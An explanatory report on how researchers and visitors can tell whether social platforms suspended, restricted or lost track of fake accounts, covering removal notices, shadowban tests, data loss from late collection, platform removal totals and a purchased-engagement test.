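Reddit also wants to make reporting easier and to treat comments accusing an account of being a bot as a signal. PPC Land warns that hostile users could exploit these changes to force people with unpopular opinions to verify themselves. Huffman's announcement did not describe specific safeguards. One Reddit user had already lost an Instagram account after Instagram mistook it for a bot. She sent in videos of herself, but Instagram did not restore the account, and she found no way to appeal to a person.

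### What volunteer moderators can do

Reddit's volunteer moderators can remove posts from their own forum, ban accounts from it, and report accounts to Reddit's staff. They can also forbid AI-written text, which Reddit itself allows. An account banned from one forum can still post in others, which limits both the ban's effect on an operator and the harm to a person banned by mistake. That person can also write to the moderators, who may know the forum well enough to recognise them.

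*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) is based on interviews with fifteen moderators about AI-generated content. The moderators said they had no reliable detection tools and had to enforce their policies using judgement and rules of thumb. Reddit has since given moderators automated tools that can "detect and suspend users likely to be spammers", according to a company statement in *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem*.

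Hidden posting histories have made part of Reddit moderators' work harder. Moderators complained that bot farms were hiding their histories to conceal coordination, according to PPC Land. Moderators often rely on an account's public history to judge it, whereas Reddit's own detection does not depend on whether the profile is public.

One moderator suggested that accounts should be at least a year old before they can hide their history, to "increase the $ cost of bot farming". According to Novaknown, a new Reddit account cost 9.3 cents on 2 November 2026, and one registered in 2022 cost 55.5 cents. At those prices, an operator who wanted 1,000 accounts with hidden histories would have to spend about $555 instead of $93, or wait a year. Genuine newcomers would also be unable to hide their posts from strangers for their first year.

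## How a removal looks from outside

When a visitor finds a suspicious account gone, the platform may have suspended it, or the owner may have deleted it, renamed it or blocked the visitor. Some platforms replace the profile with a different message in each case, and others use the same message for all of them.

### What a visitor sees

According to X, a notice covers a suspended account's posts, while an account that its owner has deactivated appears as "unavailable". Instagram's messages are much less specific. *What does "user not found" mean on Instagram?* (Android Authority, 2024) lists causes that include a mistyped or changed name, a block, a deleted or disabled account, and a ban. TechPP (2025) gives a similar list for another message, "Profile not available".

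| What happened to the account | X | Reddit | Instagram | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform suspended it | Suspension notice | Suspension notice | "User not found" or "Profile not available" | Public status "suspended" or "takendown" |
| The owner deleted it | Page unavailable | Page not found; surviving posts show the author as deleted | The same messages as for a suspension | Public status "deleted" |
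| The owner renamed it | The old address stops leading to it | Not possible | The same messages, under the old name | New handle, same permanent identifier |
| The owner made it private | Profile visible, posts hidden | No private accounts, but users can hide their posting history | Profile visible, posts hidden | No such status |
| The platform restricted its visibility | Looks normal, apart from a label on some posts | A shadowbanned profile looks missing to everyone but its owner | Looks normal | May carry a public label that apps use to hide it |
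| It is merely silent | Looks normal | Looks normal | Looks normal | Looks normal |

X can also restrict an account without suspending it. It can make a profile unavailable until the owner edits it, or withhold an account in one country only. When X locks an account until its owner supplies a phone number, it stops counting the account in follower, repost and like totals. The sudden falls in follower counts that users noticed in April 2026 could therefore be due to locked accounts as well as suspended ones.

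If X acts against a post and the author then deletes it, X displays a notice of the removal for 14 days. After that, a visitor can't tell that the platform was involved.

### Deleted, removed and shadowbanned on Reddit

Reddit marks a comment "deleted" if its author took it down and "removed" if a moderator did. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes how the word "removed" replaces the comment's text in the data Reddit supplies to researchers. On r/changemyview, the forum where the University of Zurich ran its experiment, moderators usually also reply to say which rule the comment broke and how to appeal, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019).

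Moderators can still read a removed comment unless its author also deletes it. An operator who deletes removed comments therefore takes that evidence away from moderators, although Reddit may keep a copy.

The labels "removed" and "deleted" don't show whether the author was genuine. Moderators of r/changemyview remove comments that are rude or fail to challenge the original post, and genuine users write both kinds. Reddit shows a post's author as "deleted" whether that person deleted the post or the whole account. Unless someone recorded the username beforehand, a visitor can't look up the profile.

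A shadowbanned account is harder to recognise. In 2015 Search Engine Journal quoted Reddit's definition of a shadowban, which makes a user's profile and posts visible only to that user while logged in. Moderators could still see the user's comments in forums they moderated, but anyone else who opened the profile got a "page not found" message. Reddit was replacing shadowbans with open suspensions at the time.

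The same pattern appeared in January 2021, when a Reddit user wrote that his profile looked fine when he logged in but came up as "undefined" when he logged out (markjgsmith, 2021, *I'm being disappeared on Reddit*). When the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, tried to load the profile, it was told that no such user existed. He had been trying for weeks to get a reply from a person at Reddit, and the cause is unknown.

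To a stranger, a shadowbanned Reddit profile looks like a deleted one. A moderator may be able to tell them apart, because a shadowbanned user can still write comments that the moderator sees.

### What Bluesky makes public

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that lets different companies host accounts and build apps that share the same data. Every account has a permanent identifier, so it can still be tracked after its handle changes. AT Protocol's *Account Hosting* defines a set of public statuses. "Deactivated" means the owner has paused the account, "suspended" means a host or service has paused it, and "takendown" means a host or service has closed it, probably permanently. Software can request an account's current status from its host.

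Outsiders can also record changes as they happen. According to AT Protocol, anyone can use its live stream of activity, often called the firehose, to build a complete and continually updated copy of the network's public data. AT Protocol's *Account lifecycles* explains that when an account goes down, the host sends out an event with the new status. If 200 accounts posted the same slogan and Bluesky closed them three days later, a researcher who had been recording the stream would have the posts and the approximate time of each closure.

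Some public details are easy to check even without a recording. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that operators had created Bluesky accounts posing as dissidents. OpenAI looked into this and found five accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui Bo, the dissident whose X account carried a restriction notice. A free online tool showed that all five were created on 5 December 2024.

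The stream does not give the reason for a takedown, and "deleted" can mean that either the user or the host deleted the account. A post's deletion event does not include the post, so a researcher who did not save it earlier learns only that it was deleted. Hosts can misreport an account's status, and different services can report different statuses for the same account. Deletions and takedowns are often reversed.

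Changes in how Bluesky suspends accounts can mislead anyone who counts these events. pfrazee, who works on Bluesky, was surprised to discover that the company had been suspending accounts at the host, which cut them off from every app on the network. A user could get around this by moving the account to another host. He wrote that most future suspensions would be labels that apply within an app, and that Bluesky would close accounts at the host only for illegal content and abuse of the network. A researcher who recorded only account events would then see suspensions fall sharply, even if Bluesky was suspending as many people as before.

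### Counting the missing

In a made-up example, a researcher lists 1,000 suspect accounts and checks them again three months later. The platform has suspended 500, the owners have deleted or renamed 100, and the other 400 are still up but no longer posting. On a platform that shows a distinct notice for suspended accounts, as X does, the researcher can tell the three groups apart.

On a platform that shows the same "not available" message for every missing account, the researcher sees 400 silent accounts and 600 missing ones. In this example the platform suspended 500 of the 600 missing accounts (83%), but the researcher cannot tell that from the pages. Counting all 600 as suspended would overstate the number of suspensions by 20%.

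The share of missing accounts that were suspended also depends on whose accounts are on the list. *What's in a Name?* (2017), a study of how Twitter handles pass from one account to another, found that Twitter had suspended 5% of a random sample of accounts and that owners had deleted 12%, so only 29% of the missing accounts were suspended. If a list of suspects contains many ordinary people, a missing account is therefore much weaker evidence that the platform acted.

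The 400 silent accounts may not all be dormant. According to X's *Our range of enforcement options*, X can put an account into a read-only mode, in which the owner can browse but not post. From outside, that account would look abandoned.

### Why a suspension does not prove that an account was a bot

No platform's public page gives the reason for a suspension. X says that most of the accounts it suspends are spammy or fake, and that it sometimes suspends a real person by mistake. Platforms also suspend accounts for threats and harassment, or to protect them after a hack.

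Researchers have used suspensions as confirmation that accounts belonged to information operations. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) collected accounts that interacted with, or resembled, accounts Twitter had already tied to a Turkish state-linked operation. Twitter suspended 2,454 of them, about 31%, over roughly the next year, and the paper considers it reasonable to assume that these were part of information operations.

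A 31% suspension rate is high, which supports the view that the collection contained many inauthentic accounts, but it is weaker evidence that any one account was inauthentic. If Twitter had suspended 5% of the collection for unrelated reasons, such as abuse in a political argument, that would be about 400 accounts, or one in six of those suspended.

A similar problem affects *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2023), a study of accounts that took on a new identity while keeping their followers. Their classifier flagged about 106,000 accounts as repurposed, and 28% of these were no longer on the platform two years later. They describe this as "confirming their inauthenticity". Some genuine accounts also disappear over two years, so the 28% would be more informative if compared with the rate for similar accounts that the classifier had not flagged. The 72% still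 online could include both false positives and repurposed accounts that Twitter had missed.

Twitter may have relied on some of the same signals as the researchers, such as sudden name changes. In that case both could make the same mistake about the same person, and their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

### Better evidence of what happened

A dated copy of a profile shows that the account was open on a particular day and preserves what it had posted. Copies are most useful when researchers make them before anybody suspects anything. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* recovered 4.6 million removed comments over ten months by saving comments as users posted them, checking a day later which ones moderators had removed, and looking up the original text.

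A saved copy of an account should include its permanent number as well as its handle. *What's in a Name?* took an available handle as a sign that the account had been deleted, because Twitter did not release the handles of suspended accounts. But if an account changed its handle before Twitter suspended it, the old handle became available, and the method wrongly counted the account as deleted. Recording the permanent number avoids this error, but neither the number nor a saved page explains why the account later disappeared.

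Repeated checks narrow down the date of a suspension. If an account is open on Monday and suspended on Tuesday, the platform acted between the two checks. When checks fail, the recorded dates can be wrong. In *High-level Approaches to Detect Malicious Political Activity on Twitter* (2021), a bug in the monitoring software caused it to detect many suspensions at the same moment, possibly long after Twitter had made them. The researchers had to disregard the suspension dates from before mid-April 2020, which would have wrongly suggested a wave of suspensions.

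Even frequent checks miss short suspensions. X's spam filter wrongly flagged accounts for about 12 hours in March 2026, and X later restored 99% of them. Someone who checked only during the error might have recorded those people as confirmed bots, but would have found most of their accounts restored by checking again a week later.

Checking a page from a second account or a logged-out browser can show that it is missing only for some visitors. A Reddit user can discover a shadowban this way, and an Instagram user can discover a block, since the account that blocked them remains visible to others. However, X withholds some accounts by country and hides some posts from people under 18, so two visitors may see different things for reasons other than a shadowban or block. A second view also can't distinguish a suspended Instagram account from a deleted one, because everyone gets the same message.

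Software can check an account's status through a platform's API. The standard web code for a successful request is 200, but X warns developers that a reply with that code may still contain a "Not Found" error for some of the requested posts. A script that records only the code would count those posts as live.

X's *Quickstart* describes a service that lets developers submit a list of accounts or posts and get back a reason for each one that is no longer available, such as "deleted", "suspended" or "protected". X's example for posts also includes the date of the change. Any account or post missing from the results should still be live. X says it also offers approved developers a live stream of suspensions and reinstatements. An observer can't tell from the word "suspended" what the account did.

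The data have been less complete in practice than the documentation implies. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) reports that a version of the service launched by Twitter in 2021 returned no suspensions for collections from before 2019, possibly because of a technical fault. Tweets from those collections could therefore be missing from the results and still have become unavailable.

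Removals can also be hard to date. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) examined whether X suspended more accounts after it began disclosing where accounts were based. The interface the researchers queried showed that X had suspended an account, but not when. They therefore relied on accounts whose posts they had collected after the disclosure, since X must have suspended those later. This gives the earliest possible date for each suspension, but not its cause.

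When many linked accounts disappear together, the timing is often the best sign that one decision caused it. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) used shared timing to study Facebook posts around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The researchers could not see whether Facebook had removed a missing post or its owner had deleted it or made it private. But the lifetimes of missing posts changed sharply at about 30 hours on many different pages, and owners acting independently would be very unlikely to all choose the same moment.

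The researchers also identified 185 posts as voluntary deletions. These lasted an average of 7.3 days, compared with 2.7 days for all missing posts. An unusual run of slow removals also came after Facebook announced a change in its rules. The researchers concluded that Facebook removed most of the missing posts, which is probably right, but their method can't show who took down any particular post.

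Operators can also remove their own accounts or posts all at once. Elmas cites earlier research on Turkey that found bots had created at least 47% of local trending topics on Twitter. For 70% of those fake trends, every tweet that had made the topic trend was later deleted. A researcher who saw only that the tweets were missing might conclude that Twitter had removed them. Accounts that disappear together may also be unrelated, because a faulty rule may suspend thousands of unconnected people in one morning.

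### Detecting a shadowban

In April 2023, X began to label some posts whose reach it had limited because they broke its rules. Both the author and readers can see the label. Restrictions without a label are much harder to detect, because the account and its posts still open normally.

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, ran three tests on more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020. They checked whether Twitter suggested an account when another user began typing its name, whether the account appeared in a search for its exact name, and whether its replies were visible in other people's threads. They counted an account as shadowbanned if it failed any of these tests.

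The sample started from four groups (random users, accounts that a monitoring website listed as bots, celebrities, and members of the French parliament) and added accounts they had recently interacted with. The share of accounts that were restricted ranged from 0.5% around the French politicians to 2.3% around the random users. It was 2.0% around the listed bots, but most accounts in that group were contacts of bots, not bots themselves.

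Twitter had denied shadowbanning and attributed some restrictions to bugs. Le Merrer and colleagues tested whether a bug striking accounts at random could explain the restrictions and found it very unlikely. Among the random users and their contacts, about 17% of a restricted account's contacts were also restricted, compared with 2% for an unrestricted account. This clustering fits a policy aimed at groups that behave alike, but it would also fit a less random bug, such as one that affected everybody who had joined a particular conversation.

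A failed test is good evidence of reduced visibility at that moment, since the tester can see that the account is missing from the results. Passing is much weaker evidence of normal visibility, because a platform can reduce an account's reach in ways that none of the three tests covers. The tests also work only on accounts with some activity. The study ignored anyone who had not posted since 2019, and it had to examine 13,991 random users to find 947 with recent interactions to follow. A disposable account with one post and no replies would probably have been excluded.

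Repeated testing helps because many restrictions are temporary. Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, checked about 25,000 American Twitter accounts several times in 2020 and 2021. They found that shadowbans were fairly rare but more likely for accounts that behaved like bots, so a shadowban is some evidence that an account looked automated to Twitter. Genuine people can look automated too, as the merchandise traders X suspended in September seem to have.

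None of these tests can detect a platform showing posts to fewer people in their main feed. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) looked for this on X by analysing the view counts of posts. It found patterns that suggested deliberate changes in visibility, but could not establish the cause without access to the recommendation algorithm.

Ordinary users rely on similar reasoning. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites an American survey in which 44% of those who thought they had been shadowbanned had judged it from a drop in likes, views or similar figures, and 42% had checked from a second account. A drop in views has many possible causes. An inauthentic account may lose views because the platform has suspended the other accounts that used to view and share its posts.

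Ibrahim and Girmay show that view counts can produce a false result even with plenty of data. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts on TikTok every hour from 3 to 28 April 2026. When they treated each hourly reading as a separate observation, one side of the Israel/Palestine debate seemed to get less reach, and the calculated probability of a gap that large arising by chance was below 1 in 10^140.

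But the readings were not independent, because a video's view count at 3 p.m. is almost the same as it was at 2 p.m. The roughly 173,000 readings carried only as much information as 960 independent videos, and those came from a few dozen accounts. When the researchers compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. A randomly chosen account from the better-placed side had higher reach than one from the other side about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

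They then shuffled the political labels at random, so that there could be no real effect. The test on hourly readings still produced a significant difference 95% of the time, while the test on accounts did so about 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one and posted mostly in Arabic. Larger accounts tend to get fewer views per follower, so dividing views by followers made the pro-Palestinian accounts look suppressed.

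The study covered so few accounts that it could rule out only a large gap, in which an account from one political side had higher reach than an account from the other about 75% of the time or more. It therefore does not show that TikTok treats everyone equally. Because it compared political sides, it also can't be used to determine whether TikTok has restricted a particular user. Ibrahim and Girmay recommend that audits use the account as the unit of comparison and adjust for its size, language and the age of its videos. They would leave claims about causes to experiments on the platform itself.

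### What late collection misses

A researcher who starts collecting data a month after a campaign begins can find only the accounts that are still up, and so will miss the ones the platform removed fastest.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign has 300 accounts. The platform suspends 200 of them after two days and the other 100 after 60 days. The average account lasts about 21 days, but a researcher who arrives on day 30 will find only the 100 survivors and conclude that accounts last 60 days. The researcher will think the platform was slow and the operators were careful, although the platform suspended two-thirds of the accounts after two days. A detector trained on the survivors would also learn nothing from the accounts that were easiest to catch.

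Elmas measured how many tweets from 2020 had disappeared by October 2021. The Internet Archive had saved a random 1% of all tweets from 2011 to 2021 as people posted them, including those that later vanished. Elmas drew 10,000 of these tweets a day from 2020, 3.48 million in total, and tried to collect them again. Only 61% were still available. For tweets about the conspiracy theory QAnon, the figure was 15%, mainly because Twitter had suspended 70,000 accounts that promoted it.

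Across all the collections for which Twitter gave reasons, suspensions accounted for 54% of the missing tweets, deletions for 34%, and accounts that had gone private for 10%. But suspensions explained only 16% of the missing tweets about the television series *Game of Thrones*. A missing tweet about QAnon is therefore much more likely to result from a suspension than one about a television series.

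Collecting data late can reverse a study's conclusions. According to Elmas, at least five studies of Turkish trending topics attributed a bot campaign to the public because the bots' tweets were gone by the time the researchers looked. In the United States, tweets supporting conspiracy theories were more likely to disappear than tweets criticising them, so the remaining conversation looked more sceptical than the original.

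Removed posts are also hard to obtain on Reddit. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a collection of data on moderation actions, includes none because its researchers could not get them. They instead collected comments from around June 2022, because an earlier study had found that removals peaked then. Those comments can show how people reacted to the removals, but not what the moderators had removed.

Even a live recording can miss disposable accounts if it covers only part of the platform. In a 1% sample of posts, an account that posts once has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing. A campaign of 200 such accounts would leave about two posts in the sample, with nothing to connect them unless they shared a link or a phrase.

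### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi shows how little may be left after early removals. In mid-October 2025, the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of October the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to the user, the campaign lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days.

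OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the report that translates as "right-wing symbiont". They found small numbers of posts from late October onwards on X, Pixiv (a Japanese art-sharing site) and Blogspot (Google's blogging service). The accounts' creation dates also clustered around late October. In November they found a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, which other accounts were using with the same cartoons. One YouTube channel had used both versions, which suggests that the same operators had corrected their wording.

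One surviving X account connects the original hashtag to earlier activity. It posted the hashtag on 19 November, and its only previous posts were nine replies from January 2025 that insulted a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. Chinese security forces had targeted both before. The account was apparently kept for reuse during the ten months it was inactive.

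These remnants confirm that somebody ran a campaign like the one in the status report, at about the right time and with the same rare hashtag, but not that it lost almost 200 accounts. OpenAI could not say which platforms had closed the accounts, what they had posted or how many people had seen them, and it described its evidence as "likely incomplete". A user reporting to superiors had little reason to invent losses, though early takedowns would have been a convenient excuse for poor results.

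The surviving posts had almost no audience. By 28 November no video on the YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108. Platforms may have found the removed accounts first because more people saw and reported them, in which case the surviving posts are the ones few people noticed. But accounts that lasted a few days had little time to build an audience, so the missing posts probably did not reach many people.

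The platforms may still hold records of the accounts, and EU law gives some researchers the right to request platform data. Anyone relying only on public pages would need copies of the posts that someone saved in the last days of October. Before the status report reached ChatGPT, an outsider had no reason to search for that hashtag.

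## How many fake accounts are removed

The platforms' own removal totals are millions of times larger than the losses reported in the campaign against Takaichi, and almost as hard to interpret. In March 2026 Wifredo Fernández, X's head of government affairs for the Americas, told British MPs that X had permanently suspended about 800 million accounts in 2024 for spam and platform manipulation. In the transcript, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), one MP pointed out that X had only about 600 million active users, and the chair then asked whether X had more inauthentic accounts than authentic ones.

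### Why a total is not a removal rate

X suspended the 800 million accounts over a whole year, whereas the 600 million are the people using it in a given period. Fernández said that X does not count the accounts it removes as users.

The number of fake accounts X removes doesn't determine how many of them people meet, because that also depends on how long each one lasts. A rate of 800 million removals a year is about 2.2 million a day. If the average fake account survived for one day, about 2.2 million would be open at any moment, equal to 0.4% of X's active users. If it survived for 30 days, about 66 million would be open, equal to 11%. Neither figure includes the fake accounts that X never found.

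A removal rate is the number of fakes removed divided by the number that existed, and nobody knows how many existed. X caught 99% of its fake accounts in 2024 if there were 810 million of them, but only half if there were 1.6 billion. Fernández said X was "quite confident" that its active users were authentic. When an MP cited research from 2024 that put the inauthentic share at around 12%, Fernández said he hadn't seen it.

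The company reported similar numbers when it was still called Twitter. In 2018 it was identifying 9.9 million potentially spammy or automated accounts a week, which Moore converts to 515 million a year, more than four times its daily users. Yet its estimate of the fake share was still "less than 5%", the same as in every previous year. Both figures could be right if most of those accounts lasted only minutes, but Twitter did not publish the information needed to check.

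Totals also differ in whether they include accounts stopped at registration. Fernández said that X blocks billions of attempts to create accounts every day, and that many of its actions against spam come before an account can post. He did not say how many of the 800 million had ever posted. They do not appear in the main enforcement figures, because X's *Global Transparency Report* for the second half of 2024 excludes spam and platform manipulation from its total of enforcement actions.

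Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts only the fake accounts that Facebook acts on after they are created, and leaves out the millions of registration attempts it blocks each day. Meta's definition of a fake account is broad and includes a personal profile made for a business or a pet. In written evidence to another parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) said that Facebook had acted on about 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025. The quarterly number had ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion over the previous year or so.

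PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* lists annual totals of 5.8 billion in 2022, 2.62 billion in 2023, 4.33 billion in 2024 and 3.5 billion in 2025. These swings are hard to explain from outside. Fewer people may have tried to create fake accounts in 2023, or Facebook may have got worse at finding them. It may also have started to block at registration many accounts that it used to remove a minute later, which would lower the total while making the site cleaner. VAB, the trade body that compiled the figures, represents video companies that compete with Meta for advertising, but the counts are Meta's own.

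Meta also says its systems found 99.9% of these accounts before any user reported them. Meta told Moore that the total used to calculate this percentage is the accounts Facebook found plus those that users flagged. If Facebook found 999 fakes, users reported one, and another 1,000 went unnoticed, the rate would still be 99.9%.

In its report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that the remaining fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Removals rose by about 60% between the same two quarters, from 692 million to 1.1 billion. The estimated share of fakes rose despite the additional removals, probably because more people were creating them.

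TikTok publishes removals and blocked registrations separately, at least in the United States. Between April and June 2026, its American operation removed 14.6 million fake accounts and prevented the creation of 64.8 million spam accounts (Hutchinson 2026, *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*). Counting both as removals would make the American total more than five times as large. Worldwide, TikTok removed 147.7 million fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025 (Arab News 2026, *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*) and 86.3 million in the next quarter (Associated Press of Pakistan, *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*). A new American company took over TikTok's US business in January 2026, so part of the fall may come from a change in which accounts the worldwide figure covers.

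None of these totals counts operators. If one operator keeps 1,000 accounts running and replaces them all each day after the platform removes them, the platform will remove 365,000 accounts in a year, but readers will meet as many fakes in December as in January. Meta gives a real example of persistence in its threat report for the second half of 2026, where it describes removing about 9,000 accounts and other assets run by a terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself.

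Covert political campaigns make up a very small share of such totals. The six coordinated networks described in Meta's threat report for the first half of 2026 had about 1,450 Facebook accounts combined, roughly the number of fake accounts that Facebook acts on every ten seconds.

Mistaken removals can also inflate a total, unless the company subtracts the accounts it later restores. Meta estimates that about 91% of its enforcement on Facebook was correct at the end of the first half of 2026. This figure is an average across its rules, so it can't be applied to the billion fake accounts.

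### Buying fake engagement to see what survives

To measure a removal rate, a researcher needs a list of accounts already known to be inauthentic. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) got one by paying for fake engagement. They wrote their report, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which has run versions of this test since 2019.

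Between September and November 2025, the team opened 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 nonpolitical posts. They then bought comments, likes, shares, views and followers for those posts from ten commercial sellers. The sellers delivered about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views, and the team identified 30,011 accounts behind them. Five weeks after the purchase, the team checked which of those accounts were still available.

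The main text gives the cost of this engagement as €252, but the summary gives that figure for a separate advertising test. It may belong to the advertising test, whose two parts cost €130 and €121. The main test was cheap in either case, since the team paid the ten sellers about $230 in cryptocurrency.

| Platform | Price of one fake account (euro cents) | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
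|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (a Russian network) | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 83% or 68% |

On average across the seven platforms, 50.4% of the accounts had disappeared, compared with 13% in the 2024 test, 14% in 2022 and about 20% in 2021. This is a large improvement, but the average gives each platform equal weight, so the share of all 30,011 accounts that disappeared could be quite different. VKontakte also raises the average, which is 43% for the other six platforms.

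According to the summary, X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions, but the figure for accounts in the body is 82%. "About half" may loosely describe the engagement, 57% of which was gone.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues say the platforms removed the missing accounts, which is probably true of most of them. But sellers can also delete or rename accounts, and the owner of a stolen account can take it back, which on some platforms looks the same to outsiders.

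The sellers' accounts may also be easier to catch than most, because they work for many customers and so leave many traces. Accounts in this sample also promoted cryptocurrency scams, followed Indian politicians and reposted praise for China's armed forces. An operator who runs 20 accounts for one purpose leaves a platform much less evidence.

### Engagement that outlives the accounts

Removing the accounts did not always remove their engagement. VKontakte removed 96% of the accounts, but 70% of the fake engagement remained when the team last counted it, a week earlier. On Bluesky, over half of the accounts were gone but all of the engagement remained. In these cases, customers keep most of what they paid for. Reddit addresses this problem directly by cancelling votes it judges inauthentic.

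The report gives two figures for the share of the engagement that remained on TikTok, 83.13% in the text and 68.13% in the table. The text groups TikTok with Instagram as having weak results, which fits 83.13% better, since at 68.13% TikTok would have done better than Facebook and VKontakte. But the report also names TikTok among the three platforms whose overall scores improved most. One of the two figures is probably a misprint, and the report does not contain enough information to tell which. Both are well below the 99.85% that remained in 2024.

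Sellers also delivered more slowly in 2025, completing about 76.5% of the orders within 72 hours, down from about 96% the year before. The team interprets this as a sign that platforms were detecting and blocking more of this activity. Sellers might also have delayed delivery deliberately to look less suspicious, which would still mean that detection was slowing them down.

### What a surviving account costs

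The earlier calculation of whether it pays to use an account only once assumed that an account costs 1.3 euro cents, the price of an X account in this test. The researchers averaged prices across three markets and think higher prices partly reflect stronger efforts to stop people from creating fake accounts.

However, an account's purchase price can understate the cost of having one that lasts. If bought accounts disappeared at the same rate as the ones that delivered the engagement, an operator would need to buy about 5.6 accounts on X, for 7.2 cents in total, to have one left after five weeks. On TikTok, where nearly every account survived, one lasting account would cost about the same, 7.5 cents, although an X account costs less than a fifth as much to buy. Instagram would be the cheapest at 1 cent, and VKontakte by far the most expensive at nearly €18.

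An operator who needs an account for a single post would pay the lower price, and removing the account several weeks later would not deter this use.

Some platforms were much better at preventing fake accounts from registering than at removing them later, or the reverse. When the researchers opened accounts by hand, Facebook blocked them, YouTube asked for an additional phone check, and Bluesky imposed no barriers. When they automated the process, Bluesky and Facebook suspended the accounts immediately. X and Instagram usually required a CAPTCHA, while TikTok and YouTube let software register accounts without one. TikTok was among the easiest platforms to join automatically, and it also removed the fewest accounts afterwards.

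In the advertising test, the team bought fake accounts that were ready to run adverts, then bought comments for the adverts. Under 1% of the comments bought for Facebook appeared, and none of those bought for TikTok did, while Instagram's adverts received more than three times as many as the team had ordered. Instagram and Facebook have the same owner, so a company can be strict on one service and lax on another.

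The sellers were still in business at the end of the test, despite the removals. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced about $265,000 paid to one seller, apparently based in Russia, between September 2023 and October 2025. The money came in faster during 2024, a year of many elections, and slowed afterwards.

### What happens when outsiders report accounts

Five weeks after the purchase, the researchers also reported a sample of the fake accounts to each platform and checked them again five days later. No platform had removed more than a quarter of the reported accounts. Facebook had removed the largest share, and X had removed only 2.5%, although it had already removed 82% of the purchased accounts on its own.

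The two figures for X cover different groups of accounts. X had removed about 820 of every 1,000 fake accounts before the researchers reported any. The researchers could report only the other 180, which X's systems had failed to catch for five weeks.

At its average pace over the first 35 days, X would have removed roughly 22% of the remaining accounts every five days (1 − 0.18^(5/35)), even without any reports. It removed only 2.5% in five days, so it had evidently already removed the accounts it could recognise.

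That explains why X's automatic systems did not catch the survivors, but a report should give a platform new information. Reporting may have helped on Facebook, which removed nearly 25% of the reported accounts in five days. At its earlier pace, it would have removed about 7% of the remaining accounts in that time. The researchers had no comparison group of unreported survivors, so the difference could have another cause, such as a sweep in the same week.

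The researchers concluded that platforms rely more on their own detection than on users' reports. Direct contact worked better than reporting with TikTok, the only company that agreed to discuss the findings. TikTok removed the fake engagement from a sample of posts that the researchers sent it, but not from the other posts in the test.

X had been no more responsive to better-known reports. When eleven organisations published their findings on Doppelgänger in September 2024, 663 of the 1,366 posts they had found were still up. According to Science Feedback, X knew about the report before publication, and European media covered it widely. Three weeks after publication, 656 of the 663 were still up.

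Those posts also came from accounts that had already survived for more than two months, so the same selection applies. But these reports came from researchers who had connected each account to a known Russian campaign, which gave X far more evidence than an ordinary user report. X may have disagreed with the evidence or not dealt with the reports yet. Publicity doesn't explain the difference between cases either. X suspended most of the accounts that Meta had named in 2023 only after a newspaper article, but wide coverage had no visible effect this time.

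Even when X responds, it may not say how many accounts it acted on. The Foreign Affairs Committee's chair asked Fernández about 1,300 accounts that had posed as Scottish nationalists and stopped posting when Iran shut down its internet. The accounts had reportedly received 224 million views. Fernández said X had acted on "a number of accounts" matching the public reports, using both its own detection and outside help, but he did not have the figure.

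### Test bots and the accounts nobody has found

In 2024 researchers at the University of Notre Dame tested Facebook, Instagram, Threads, LinkedIn, Mastodon, Reddit, TikTok and X by launching bots on them, and published a harmless test post from a bot on all eight. Meta's platforms were the hardest, with three suspensions before a fourth attempt succeeded. TikTok's CAPTCHAs slowed the researchers down a little, and they had no trouble on Reddit, Mastodon and X. All the bots were still up when the results came out.

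This test was done before Reddit and X began asking suspicious accounts to prove that a person is present. It checked whether a bot could get in. It does not show how long a busy bot would have lasted, since a platform has little reason to remove a bot that has published one harmless post.

The tests that did follow active accounts all began with accounts that somebody had noticed. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought theirs from sellers who advertise openly. The Doppelgänger researchers found theirs with a narrow search. The TBTrackerX team used bait posts, and X suspended 57% to 67% of the malicious accounts the team found. An LLM-driven account that writes varied replies and attracts no suspicion would not appear in any of these samples, so their removal rates do not apply to it.

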